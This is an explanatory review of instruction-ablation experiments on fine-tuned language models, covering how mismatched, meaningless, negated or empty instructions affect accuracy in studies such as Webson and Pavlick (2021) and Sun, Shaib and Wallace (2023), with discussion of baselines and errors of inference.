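# How fine-tuned models respond to mismatched, repeated or meaningless instructions

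## What a broken instruction can test

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, a type of fine-tuning, the model trains on many tasks, each with a written instruction. The aim is a model that can follow instructions even for tasks it hasn't practised. But a model can answer correctly without using the instruction. To test whether it uses the instruction, researchers break it, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and see whether the answers change. This kind of experiment is called an instruction ablation.

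In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN, an early and much-copied example with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and fine-tuned the model on the resulting mixture. For film reviews, an instruction might be "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", followed by the review, and the correct output is a single word.

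Film reviews are then a seen task for the model, meaning that the fine-tuning data included examples of it. An unseen task is one that the researchers kept out of the fine-tuning data and used only for testing. Wei and colleagues used a strict definition of unseen. They sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster, so a second collection of film reviews would not qualify. This matters for ablations because a model without the instruction can still rely on its training for a seen task, but has much less to rely on for an unseen one.

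### Seven ways to break an instruction

This example pairs the review "Two hours I will never get back" with the instruction "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative." The review is the same in every row below.

| Kind of instruction | What the model receives before the review | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task's | Decide whether this email message is urgent or routine. | Length, grammar, ordinary vocabulary, the form of a two-way choice | The fit between request and review; the names of the labels |
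| Shuffled words | negative review whether or this positive Decide is film | Length and every word, label names included | Grammar and word order |
| Random words | harbour tablet seven quietly orange protocol beneath lend window | Number of words, real vocabulary | Grammar, topic, label names |
| Random characters | qZrvKe mWtxoPd jHug bXwq TneyLk vR gsUfqmCz pD kYhrwbTo | Number of letters and spaces | Vocabulary and everything built on it |
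| Repeated characters | xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx | The presence of some text in the usual place | All content, and all difference between one task and another |
| Negated | Decide whether this film review is positive or negative. Answer the opposite of the correct answer. | Grammar, vocabulary, topic, label names | Nothing; it reverses the right answer |
| Empty | (nothing) | The review alone | The whole instruction, its length included |

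An instruction from another task is well formed but mismatched with the input. Instructions made of random words, random characters or repeated characters are meaningless. Most of these instructions are informative only when compared with another. If a model does as well with a shuffled instruction as with the original, word order contributed little, and the key words may have been enough. If it then does worse with random words than with shuffled ones, the key words mattered. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) uses a shuffled instruction to test whether word order matters and an unrelated snippet of text to test for dependence on meaning.

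A mismatched instruction tests how much a familiar-looking request influences a model. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) used observed instructions, whose exact wording had appeared in the fine-tuning data. Each belonged to a different task with the same kind of answer. A model that does well under such an instruction may be responding to the familiar phrasing, or to the input alone.

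Negating an instruction reverses its meaning, whereas the other changes in the table remove information. This makes it easier to tell whether a model is following the instruction, guessing or overlooking the change than it is with most ablations. Suppose a task has two labels and the experimenter scores the model against the original answers. A model that follows the negated instruction perfectly scores 0%, a model that guesses scores about 50%, and a model that overlooks the negation scores the same as before.

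The names of the labels can also reach the model by another road. Wei and colleagues appended to each classification item a list of its possible answers under the word OPTIONS, and with such a list in place "positive" and "negative" survive the loss of the instruction. Breaking the instruction and dropping the list are two different acts, and experiments sometimes do both at once. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Sun and colleagues kept the list under their negated instructions. Their nonsensical templates have no list, only a line such as "Darth Vader requires you to answer to the dark side" and then the text of the item. A lower score with Darth Vader may owe something to the missing list. (It is also a perfectly grammatical sentence. "Nonsense" in this literature can mean anything from that to random keystrokes, so it pays to look at the actual strings.)

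A harmless change is a useful control because any rewording may shift the score slightly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, predicts almost no effect from replacing a word with a synonym, a somewhat larger effect from using a more abstract word, and the largest effect from naming an object absent from the scene.

### Why random letters are stranger than random words

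A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units a language model works with. In the common method, byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes, the tokenizer starts from a body of text split into bytes, roughly single characters. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats. It then applies the same merges to new text in the same order. Frequent words end up as single tokens and uncommon words as several, as *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) explains. So "film" is probably one token, while "bXwq" splits into several because it matches almost nothing that the tokenizer learned to merge.

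Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty*, measured the effect on commands for a simulated robot arm, using a different tokenizer that had also learned from natural text. Their normal instructions averaged 12.9 words and 20.2 tokens. Replacing each token with a random one left the average at 20.2 tokens. Replacing the letters of each word with random letters kept the number of words the same but raised the average to 49.7 tokens. The model therefore received instructions with more than twice as many tokens, made of fragments that rarely appear side by side in ordinary text.

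An experimenter can keep the number of words or the number of tokens constant, but generally not both. The random-token instructions, for example, averaged 15.2 words. If random letters do more damage than random words, the cause could therefore be the extra length or the loss of real words. Parekh and colleagues suspect that part of their model handles longer sequences poorly.

### Breaking the instruction in testing or in training

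Sun and colleagues took already trained models and changed only the text of the prompt. This test-time ablation tests whether a particular model, trained on normal instructions, depends on the instruction in its prompt.

In a training-time ablation, the model learns from broken or missing instructions from the start. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) retrained their models each time they removed or shuffled part of the task definitions, and damaged the test prompts in the same way. This kind of ablation measures how much the definition adds to what a model could learn from everything else. Their model with no definition still saw two worked examples of the task in each prompt, so its score does not show how a model performs without any information about the task.

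Some designs fall between the two. Wei and colleagues trained one version of FLAN on bare inputs and outputs, then tested it with ordinary instructions, because the inputs alone would not have specified the task. It did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the version trained on instructions. This is evidence that training on instructions helps a model use them later, but not that the finished model's output depends closely on their content. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) damages the training instructions only partly, for instance by shuffling or deleting a quarter of the words. Much of the meaning survives, so the experiment tests tolerance of typing errors more than whether the model needs the instruction.

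If the experimenter assigns each task its own random string during training, the model can learn the string as a name for the task. Drawing a new string for every example, or using the same "xxx" for all tasks, keeps the string from identifying the task.

### What to compare a score with

Suppose a model still labels 70 out of 100 reviews correctly after the instruction is removed. If 70 of the reviews are negative, a program that always prints "negative" does just as well. This is the majority-label baseline. Guessing between the two allowed answers would score about 50. Output drawn at random from everything the model could print would score close to zero, so a model can beat that baseline just by learning what an answer looks like.

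*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) fine-tuned a model of 770 million parameters on a large collection of English tasks and tested it on unseen ones. On classification tasks, the model got 12.78% exactly right before tuning and 43% after tuning on a single example per task, about the same as the 42.6% expected from guessing among the allowed answers. The share of outputs that were allowed answers rose from 27% to 97%, so light tuning had taught the model the answer format and, judging by the score, little else. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, which guessing alone doesn't explain.

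Comparing scores with the same baseline can help avoid judging a model unfairly. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.03% on these tasks, well below guessing, largely because more than a third of its outputs were not among the allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those labels, it scored 51.31%.

An ablation can mislead if its results aren't compared with a baseline. Yin and colleagues tested BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, on classification, using a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. It scored 48.92 with full task definitions and 49.08 with shuffled ones. Picking an allowed label at random scores 53.36, so there is little sign that the model was using the definitions even when they were intact. The similar scores therefore don't show that shuffling is harmless.

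The probability of success by chance is harder to calculate for a robot arm. The model in Parekh and colleagues' paper picks 14 coordinates for each movement, 12 of them from 50 values each and two from 100 each. They put the probability of a correct movement by luck at 1 in 800, which they calculated by adding the numbers of values. Under the independence they assume, they should have multiplied them, which gives about 1 in 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Neither figure is much use as a baseline, because many slightly different movements will put a block in a bowl, and a trained model does not pick coordinates blindly. A better baseline comes from their discussion of a sweeping task, where a model without instructions has an even chance of choosing the right kind of object to sweep.

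### Two errors of inference

A score may fall because the input is strange, even if the model had not been using the meaning of the instruction. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this effect most clearly, using images. It replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value. A classifier trained on clean images, which normally got 76.68% right, dropped to 0.5% on the damaged ones. Classifiers trained from scratch on the damaged images got 63.53% right. The remaining tenth of each image therefore still held most of what a classifier needed, and the drop to 0.5% was due more to unfamiliar input than to lost information.

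Something similar can happen with instructions. Parekh and colleagues tested four model designs on robot commands that mix words with pictures of objects. On the easiest level, one design succeeded in 82.7% of episodes with intact instructions, 36.3% with only the words masked, and 52.4% with both the words and the pictures masked. Lost information cannot explain why masking both did less harm than masking the words alone. The other three designs did not show this reversal, so it is a reason for caution about the method rather than a general rule.

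Retraining a model on damaged inputs makes them familiar to it, but Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a retrained model is a different model, so its behaviour cannot show what the original one relied on. They also consider test-time ablation unsafe, because a model's response to a kind of input it never met in training depends partly on accidents such as its random starting values. Their compromise is to add damaged copies of the examples to the normal training data, so that a single model becomes familiar with both. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six text datasets. The compromise seems sensible for instructions too, although it changes the model before the study begins.

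When a broken instruction lowers a model's performance, the cause may be the loss of a surface cue rather than the loss of meaning, even if the instruction's strangeness played no part. A surface cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in training without carrying the meaning of the instruction. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset built to show this, in which each answer is given away by a pair of code words, one in each of two sentences. A model needs both sentences to do better than chance, and with both it can answer perfectly without understanding either.

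If a model's score does not fall when its instruction is broken, the model could do without the instruction on those items. It may have been able to work out the task from the rest of the input. For example, a film review followed by the options "positive" and "negative" hardly needs an explanation. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from an unchanged score that the model cannot read the instruction, because the test does not show what the model would do if it needed the instruction.

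Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested a closely related question in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their model had to decide whether a first sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, against 91% for a model given both, so the first sentence was often unnecessary. They then picked items that a simpler model had got right, most of them probably answerable from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. The model given both sentences gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible changes of label, but in only 42% for the sixth, from "neither" to "supports". The model therefore usually used the first sentence, even though it could often have answered correctly without it.

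A test instruction should be one that a model can obey only by changing its answer. If the instruction asks whether our review mentions a length of time, a model that follows it should print "yes", and a model that prints "negative" has not followed it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) automates a similar test for two-part inputs by replacing one part and checking whether the prediction changes, with no retraining. The scoring must also allow the new answer. Sun and colleagues counted the most probable of an item's allowed choices as the model's answer. Under that rule, a model that would have obeyed the email instruction by printing "routine" is still scored as answering "positive" or "negative", so the score doesn't show that it obeyed.

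## Irrelevant and misleading prompts in few-shot learning: Webson and Pavlick, 2021

In 2021 many researchers assumed that a written prompt helps a language model the way instructions help a person, by explaining the task so that fewer examples are needed. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with prompts that explained nothing or explained the wrong task. Much of the later work on broken instructions builds on their experiment. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores don't describe current models.

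The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. If the premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", the answer is no. Most experiments used the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) dataset, in which the answer for every pair is yes or no. The answer is yes for 52.7% of the test pairs, so a program that always answers "yes" gets that score.

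### The templates, the answer words and the models

A template is a fixed wording with gaps for the two sentences. Webson and Pavlick wrote all 31 of their templates before the main experiments so that they could not pick wordings to suit their argument.

| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | PREMISE Are we justified in saying that "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | PREMISE Can that be paraphrased as: "HYPOTHESIS"? |
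| Extremely misleading | 5 | PREMISE Is this French? HYPOTHESIS |
| Irrelevant | 5 | PREMISE Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Empty | 6 | PREMISE HYPOTHESIS |

The misleading templates are mismatched instructions. The moderately misleading ones ask about something close to inference, such as paraphrase or summary. An irrelevant template contains no task, only a remark about zoning or Japanese soup stock placed between the two sentences.

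The model replies with one word, and the experimenter decides which word stands for which answer. Webson and Pavlick used "yes" and "no" by default, and in a separate experiment they tried twelve other pairs: six with similar meanings, such as "true" and "false", three reversed, such as "no" for yes and "yes" for no, and three arbitrary, such as "cat" and "dog". Like Sun and colleagues, they counted the more likely of the allowed words as the model's answer.

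Webson and Pavlick tested eight models. ALBERT has 235 million parameters, and T5 came in three sizes from 770 million to 11 billion. T0, in two sizes, is T5 after instruction tuning on more than 60 datasets, none of them for natural language inference, and T0++ was tuned on even more datasets. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Every model except GPT-3 was trained few-shot, on a small number of labelled pairs in one template, and then tested on other pairs in the same template. With a broken template, this is a small training-time ablation. The number of training pairs ranged from 4 to 256, but cost limited the 11-billion-parameter models to 16. OpenAI's quotas ruled out fine-tuning GPT-3, so its prompt included 16 solved examples instead.

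### How fast the models learned

The table gives median accuracy, in per cent, for two of the models after training on 4, 32 and 128 pairs.

| Template | ALBERT, 4 | ALBERT, 32 | ALBERT, 128 | T0 (3B), 4 | T0 (3B), 32 | T0 (3B), 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 58.3 | 70.2 | 78.3 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| Irrelevant | 63.0 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 65.3 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| Moderately misleading | 56.5 | 65.2 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 81.9 |
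| Extremely misleading | 58.8 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 63.4 | 72.6 | 80.9 |
| Empty | 55.6 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 72.4 |

Webson and Pavlick found no statistically significant difference between instructive and irrelevant templates in any of the eight models. ALBERT and T0, for example, learned about as fast with an irrelevant remark about zoning in the prompt as with a proper question. Misleading templates did more harm, but not consistently. Six of the eight models did significantly worse with at least one of the two misleading kinds than with instructive templates, but ALBERT lost most from the moderately misleading ones and T0 from the extremely misleading ones. Seven of the eight models did significantly worse with empty templates.

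The claim about irrelevant templates is less well supported for some of the other models. With 128 pairs, the 3-billion-parameter T5 reached 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones. GPT-3 scored 65.3% and 61.0%, a four-point gap when the effective baseline is 52.7%. The GPT-3 gap was not statistically significant, but the test compared ten templates with five and ran each only once, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

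Punctuation explains part of the success of the irrelevant templates. Every one of them puts the hypothesis in quotation marks and follows it with a question mark, which hints that the task is to confirm or deny it. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse with irrelevant templates but not with instructive ones. T5 did not show this effect.

The labelled pairs also teach the task, whatever question the template contains. In a hand count of 30 training pairs, the hypothesis followed from the premise in 17 and was a paraphrase of it in only one. A person who took the paraphrase question literally would soon notice that the labels didn't fit it, and switch to the task they did fit. A model that learns well under a misleading template may never have used the question, or may have used it at first and then dropped it, and the learning curves look the same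 in both cases.

### Changing "yes" and "no"

Changing the answer words did far more harm than changing the template. With 32 training examples and its best instructive template, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the same two words reversed. With many of the arbitrary pairs of answer words, models struggled to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 training examples. Near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree" also slowed learning, and that gap closed only at 256 examples. T0 learned faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", with "yes" and "no" as answers, than from one that asked the right question with "cat" and "dog" as answers.

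Webson and Pavlick see part of this result as encouraging, since a model that responds to the meaning of words should be slow to use "no" to mean yes. They see the rest as a failing, because a person would work out a cat-and-dog code within a few tries. That comparison seems harsh, because the templates didn't explain the code and T0 had to infer from the labels that "cat" meant yes. Its slowness is weak evidence of what it would have done if told to print "cat".

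Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, did tell models in the instruction which word to print for each label. On nine two-way classification datasets, they used the usual words, neutral words such as "foo" and "bar", or the usual words reversed. Three OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral words as with the usual ones, while models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse. Reversed words were harder: GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower with them on average, and only about as well as chance when they were the datasets' own label names, although large models did well on some tasks, such as sentiment. Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned version of T5, scored below 50% with reversed words, so it mostly kept printing the usual label.

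### Instruction-tuned models without examples

Only the instruction-tuned models did much better than chance when given no labelled pairs to learn from. Averaged over the templates of each kind, the smaller T0 scored 65.7% with instructive templates, 64.8% with extremely misleading ones and 60.5% with irrelevant ones. The kind of template made much more difference to T0++, which scored 82.4% with instructive templates, 73.1% with moderately misleading ones, 63.5% with extremely misleading ones and 57.7% with irrelevant ones. Webson and Pavlick found no other model in which instructive templates significantly beat every other kind.

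Even so, T0++ scored 77.6% with the template "Is this grammatically correct?", about the same as its 77.3% with "Are we justified in saying" that the hypothesis is true. Experts wrote the sentences, so a model that judged their grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. The 77.6% score is the experiment's best evidence that a model did inference when the prompt was for a different task.

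T0++'s score of 48.4% for "Is this French?" is harder to interpret. Taking the question literally and answering "no" every time would score 47.3%, so the model may have done that. But three of the irrelevant templates, which ask nothing about French, produced scores between 48.0% and 50.9%, so it may just have leaned towards one answer whenever the prompt was unhelpful. A preliminary test on pronouns raises the same doubt. T0 averaged 62.1% when the template asked whom a pronoun referred to and 62.0% when it asked something else, such as whether the two had married. Five of the eight misleading templates gave exactly 63.46%, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to every item under them.

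### The same prompts given to people

Webson and Pavlick (2021) assumed in their argument that people would do much better with an instructive prompt than with a misleading, irrelevant or empty one. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving 22 of the 2021 prompts, lightly edited, to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Filled in with sentence pairs, the prompts made 194 items, and at least three people answered each one. Each participant answered one test item with yes or no and got no feedback, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. Four control items followed. The study collected 597 responses and dropped 93 from people who finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds.

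For the misleading prompts, the researchers picked pairs by hand so that the question asked and the inference task always had opposite answers. In one pair, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second sentence calls the female a buck. The prompt asks whether the two share many similar words, which they do, but the second does not follow from the first. A participant who follows such prompts perfectly therefore scores 0% on inference.

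Four models answered the same items. The figures are median accuracies on the inference task, in per cent.

| Prompt | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 83.3 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 78.1 |
| Misleading | 60.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 26.8 |
| Irrelevant | 70.8 | 54.2 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Empty | 79.2 | 50.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

People mostly followed the misleading prompts. Their median score on inference was 26.8%, so they answered the question actually asked about 73% of the time. Flan-T5, which had been tuned on inference tasks, did so 20% of the time. GPT-4 was close to the human figure, but its behaviour varied considerably between prompts. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, it did inference on every item. T0++ and GPT-3.5 scored 60% on inference, which is not far from chance, so their scores are weaker evidence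 that they were doing inference regardless of the prompt.

Irrelevant prompts hardly affected people, who scored 75.9% with them and 78.1% with instructive ones. When the prompt was a stray remark about zoning that requested nothing, people apparently judged whether the second sentence was true given the first. Webson and colleagues therefore withdrew half of the earlier criticism and now call the same tendency in models "more a feature than a bug". They describe people and models as behaving alike here, but the medians on these items suggest that irrelevant prompts affected the models more. The models showed the expected advantage of instructive prompts, losing between 12.5 and 37.5 points when the prompt was irrelevant.

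Webson and colleagues concede that inference may be an unusually natural task to perform on two sentences and a question mark, and people might not fall back so readily on another task. Some of the workers may also have met inference in earlier paid studies, and a pilot to check this was inconclusive. A further weakness is that, for at least eight of the ten misleading prompts, all five items given to the models had the same literal answer, so a model that always printed "no" would look perfectly obedient on some prompts and perfectly disobedient on others. The human participants also answered two control items with the opposite answers. Among the 238 who got both right, the median score on the misleading test items was 0%, although selecting people for their obedience on similar questions partly produces that result.

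A small pilot with students helps explain the 2021 learning curves. Each student answered 32 items under one prompt, with or without feedback based on the inference task. A student given the paraphrase prompt without feedback judged paraphrases, while one given the same prompt with feedback soon realized that the marking followed inference and answered accordingly. The second student had clearly read the prompt, but would still have counted as learning well under a misleading template. Others reinterpreted the question even without feedback. After seeing one grammatical sentence after another, one participant wrote, "I thought that maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement".

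### Why a misleading prompt tests more than an irrelevant one

Here, a reader is someone who acts on the prompt, and a guesser is someone who works out the task from everything else. If the question in the prompt and the original task have different answers on a share *d* of the items, a perfect reader scores 1 − *d* on the original task. If a guesser scores *a* on that task, the guesser's score minus the reader's is *a* + *d* − 1.

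For the grammar template on RTE, *d* is 0.473. With an *a* of about 0.78, the reader and the guesser are 25 points apart. On the hand-picked items of 2023, where *d* is 1, the same guesser would be 78 points above the reader. An irrelevant prompt contains no instruction for the task, so the reader falls back on the obvious task and scores about the same as the guesser. A high score on irrelevant prompts therefore cannot show that the model failed to read them, however many are tested. This makes the most consistent result of 2021, the equal learning curves for instructive and irrelevant templates, weak evidence on whether models use their instructions. The single grammar template provides stronger evidence.

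The same reasoning applies to *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated search to find prompts with no apparent connection to the task. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimised for each benchmark. Three smaller models did about as well with the unrelated prompts as with the best alternative. But the unrelated prompts still told the model to answer the user's question, and the question set the task. A reader who understood the prompts perfectly could have scored just as well, so the result shows that odd wording can change performance, but not that the model overlooked what the prompt meant.

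Prompts that require a different answer are more revealing. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, gave models ordinary prompts and negated versions of them. Most methods averaged about 50% across the two, as would a model that ignored every negation when there are two possible answers. The best method trailed people by 31.3% on average. The swapped instructions that Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5 also call for something other than the usual task.

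Larger models have since become much better at this. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the correct number. Among the questions a model normally got right, they counted how often it still gave its usual answer. On school reading-comprehension questions, this happened 95.7% of the time with 0.8 billion parameters, 80.7% with 4 billion, 25.1% with 9 billion and 4.2% with 27 billion. The exact wording mattered most for mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave its usual answer 57.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across three phrasings of the same request, so it must have followed at least one phrasing almost always and another almost never. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest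 model did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model, failing to double its answer 17.7% of the time compared with 5.2%.

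## Another task's instruction given to Flan-T5: Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023

Webson and Pavlick varied the request in a prompt, and Sun and colleagues also varied whether the model had seen the exact wording during fine-tuning. They reported that a familiar instruction for the wrong task works better than a correct instruction in new words. This would suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to recognise phrases more than to carry out requests. However, the results for individual datasets support this conclusion less well than the averages do, and the results for negated instructions are evidence against it.

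### Six kinds of instruction

The model was the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, tuned on a larger successor to the mixture used for FLAN. The test items came from seven datasets in BIG-bench, a collaboratively built benchmark of 204 tasks. For each kind of instruction, the table gives an example from one of the seven datasets, language identification, and the average accuracy over all seven in per cent.

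| Kind | Example | Wording in the fine-tuning data? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | Classify the given news commentary into the language in which it is written | Yes | 60.45 |
| Another task's | Given a set of four words, generate the category that the words belong to | Yes | 57.4 |
| Newly written | Please give the language used in the following sentence | No | 56.8 |
| Task designer's | Select the correct language among the choices | No | 56.4 |
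| Nonsensical | The council of street raccoons demands you respond to their inquisition | No | 39.3 |
| Negated | The closest instruction with "not" inserted before "written" | Yes, except for the negation | 30.0 |

The closest instructions came from the most similar task in the fine-tuning data. The mismatched ones came from an unrelated task with the same kind of answer. Graduate students wrote the new instructions, and the task designer's instruction came with the dataset. Each dataset had four to ten instructions of each kind, but only one from the task designer.

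### Familiar wording against correct meaning

The mismatched instructions beat the newly written ones by 0.6 points on average, scoring higher on four datasets and lower on three. The standard deviation between instructions was about 2 points for both kinds, and it reached 6.3 points for the mismatched instructions on one dataset. Treating the datasets as seven paired results gives a standard error of about 1 point for the 0.6-point difference, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. Leaving out either the empirical judgments or the conceptual combinations dataset shrinks the average difference to about 0.1 points. Sun and colleagues write that the mismatched instructions beat both kinds of correct but unfamiliar instruction in most cases, but their results show this on only three of the seven datasets.

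The ranking of instructions also varies widely between datasets. On conceptual combinations, which asks about the meaning of unusual word pairings, the mismatched instructions scored highest, at 78.9%. The task designer's instruction scored 58.3%, below the 63.7% for nonsense about raccoons and squirrels. On crash blossoms, which asks about the part of speech of words in ambiguous headlines, the task designer's instruction scored highest, at 63.2%, and the mismatched ones scored 50.0%. On language identification, the closest instructions scored 38.9%, almost ten points more than the mismatched ones.

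Two other comparisons in the same data are more informative, because each varies mainly one thing. The closest and the mismatched instructions were equally familiar, so the 3.1-point drop from the closest to the mismatched is roughly the effect of asking for the wrong task. The newly written instructions suited the task, as the closest ones did, so their 3.7-point drop is roughly the effect of unfamiliar wording. This second gap is fairly consistent, with the closest instructions ahead on six of the seven datasets. The two effects nearly cancel when mismatched instructions are compared with newly written ones. Wording and meaning each seem to have mattered a little, while most of the accuracy seems to have depended on neither.

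The 3.1 points probably understate the importance of meaning, because some of the mismatched instructions still partly fit the task. In the logical sequence dataset, the model has to find the list in chronological order. One of the five mismatched instructions for this dataset was just "Multi-choice problem", and two others were to answer a multiple-choice question about mathematics or physics. A model that followed any of these three would still have tried to pick the right option.

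Other instructions were impossible to follow. In the intent recognition dataset, the model has to identify what a speaker wants, but one mismatched instruction asked it to classify an Indian dish. The experiment filled the template's slot for categories with the speaker's possible intentions. None of these described a dish, so the only sensible response was to do the original task. Accuracy was 93.1% with the mismatched instructions and 93.6% with the closest ones, but a careful human reader might have shown the same pattern.

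How much unfamiliar wording lowered performance is also uncertain, because the new instructions often changed the layout of the answers too. Nine of the ten new instructions for language identification labelled the languages with letters from A to K, whereas the closest instructions listed the language names. The mismatched instructions generally kept the layouts of the Flan collection, so they had an advantage in answer format as well as in wording.

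### What the negated instructions show

Negated instructions repeat almost every word of a familiar instruction, but Flan-T5 scored half as high with them as with the closest instructions, and lower than with nonsense instructions. Familiar wording alone was therefore not enough for a high score. However, the scoring counts the original answer as correct, so a low score may mean that the model followed the negated instruction.

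An obedient model's expected score helps to test this. Suppose a model answers *a* per cent of the items correctly under the closest instruction, and each item has *k* possible answers. An obedient model avoids the answer it would normally give and, as a simplifying assumption, picks among the others with equal probability. It can then match the original answer only on items it would normally get wrong, with probability 1/(*k* − 1) for each. Its expected score is therefore (100 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) per cent, compared with *a* per cent for a model that ignores the negation.

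The instruction templates reveal the number of possible answers for five of the seven datasets. All scores in the table are in per cent.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Chance | Expected if the model overlooks the negation | Expected if it obeys | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual combinations | 4 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 7.3 | 11.2 |
| Logical sequence | 4 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Empirical judgments | 3 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
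| Epistemic reasoning | 2 | 50.0 | 62.8 | 37.2 | 65.5 |
| Language identification | 11 | 9.1 | 38.9 | 6.1 | 36.9 |

Given negated instructions, Flan-T5 scored less than half of chance on conceptual combinations and logical sequence, close to what a model that obeyed the negation would score. Confusion normally moves a score towards chance. To score this far below chance, a model must use information about the right answer to avoid it, unless it favours a label that is seldom correct. Flan-T5 apparently overlooked the negation on language identification and on epistemic reasoning, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On epistemic reasoning, the negated instructions even had the highest score of the six kinds. On empirical judgments, where the task is to judge whether two events are causally related, the possible outcomes are too close together to tell whether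 the model obeyed the negation.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on the Gopher family of models, provides a rough baseline for the other two datasets. Its smallest model, a very weak one with 44 million parameters, scored 17.6% on intent recognition and 48.5% on crash blossoms when given five worked examples in the prompt. On intent recognition, Flan-T5 scored 93.6% with the closest instructions and 28.0% with negated ones, so the negation changed a large share of its answers, though not all of them. On crash blossoms, its score fell from 53.6% to 28.6%, well below the small Gopher model's.

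The form of the negation may explain some of these differences. The conceptual combinations prompt ended with "The answer is not:", just before the model's reply. The logical sequence instructions asked for the "incorrect" answer. The language identification prompt had a single "not" in the middle of a familiar sentence, and this was the negation the model most clearly failed to follow. Sun and colleagues used only one form of negation on each dataset, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of the form from that of the task. It does show that Flan-T5 could follow a change in meaning, at least in some prompts, when the surrounding words were familiar.

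### New wording in the wider study

The comparison of six kinds was a follow-up to a larger test of new wording. Thirty-six graduate students wrote 319 instructions for more than 80 tasks. The main comparison used 160 of these, with 20 for MMLU (a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects) and ten for each of 14 BIG-bench datasets. Sun and colleagues compared them with instructions from each model's fine-tuning data that were general enough to suit any task of the same type. One of the models, Alpaca, is an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. The scores below are percentages and give equal weight to MMLU and to three groups of BIG-bench tasks.

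| Model | Observed wording | New wording | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average loss in this table is 3.8 points. The paper's text gives losses of more than five points on average and 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5, but the table does not support these higher figures. In a later version, Sun and colleagues report that the loss was statistically significant for every model except T0++.

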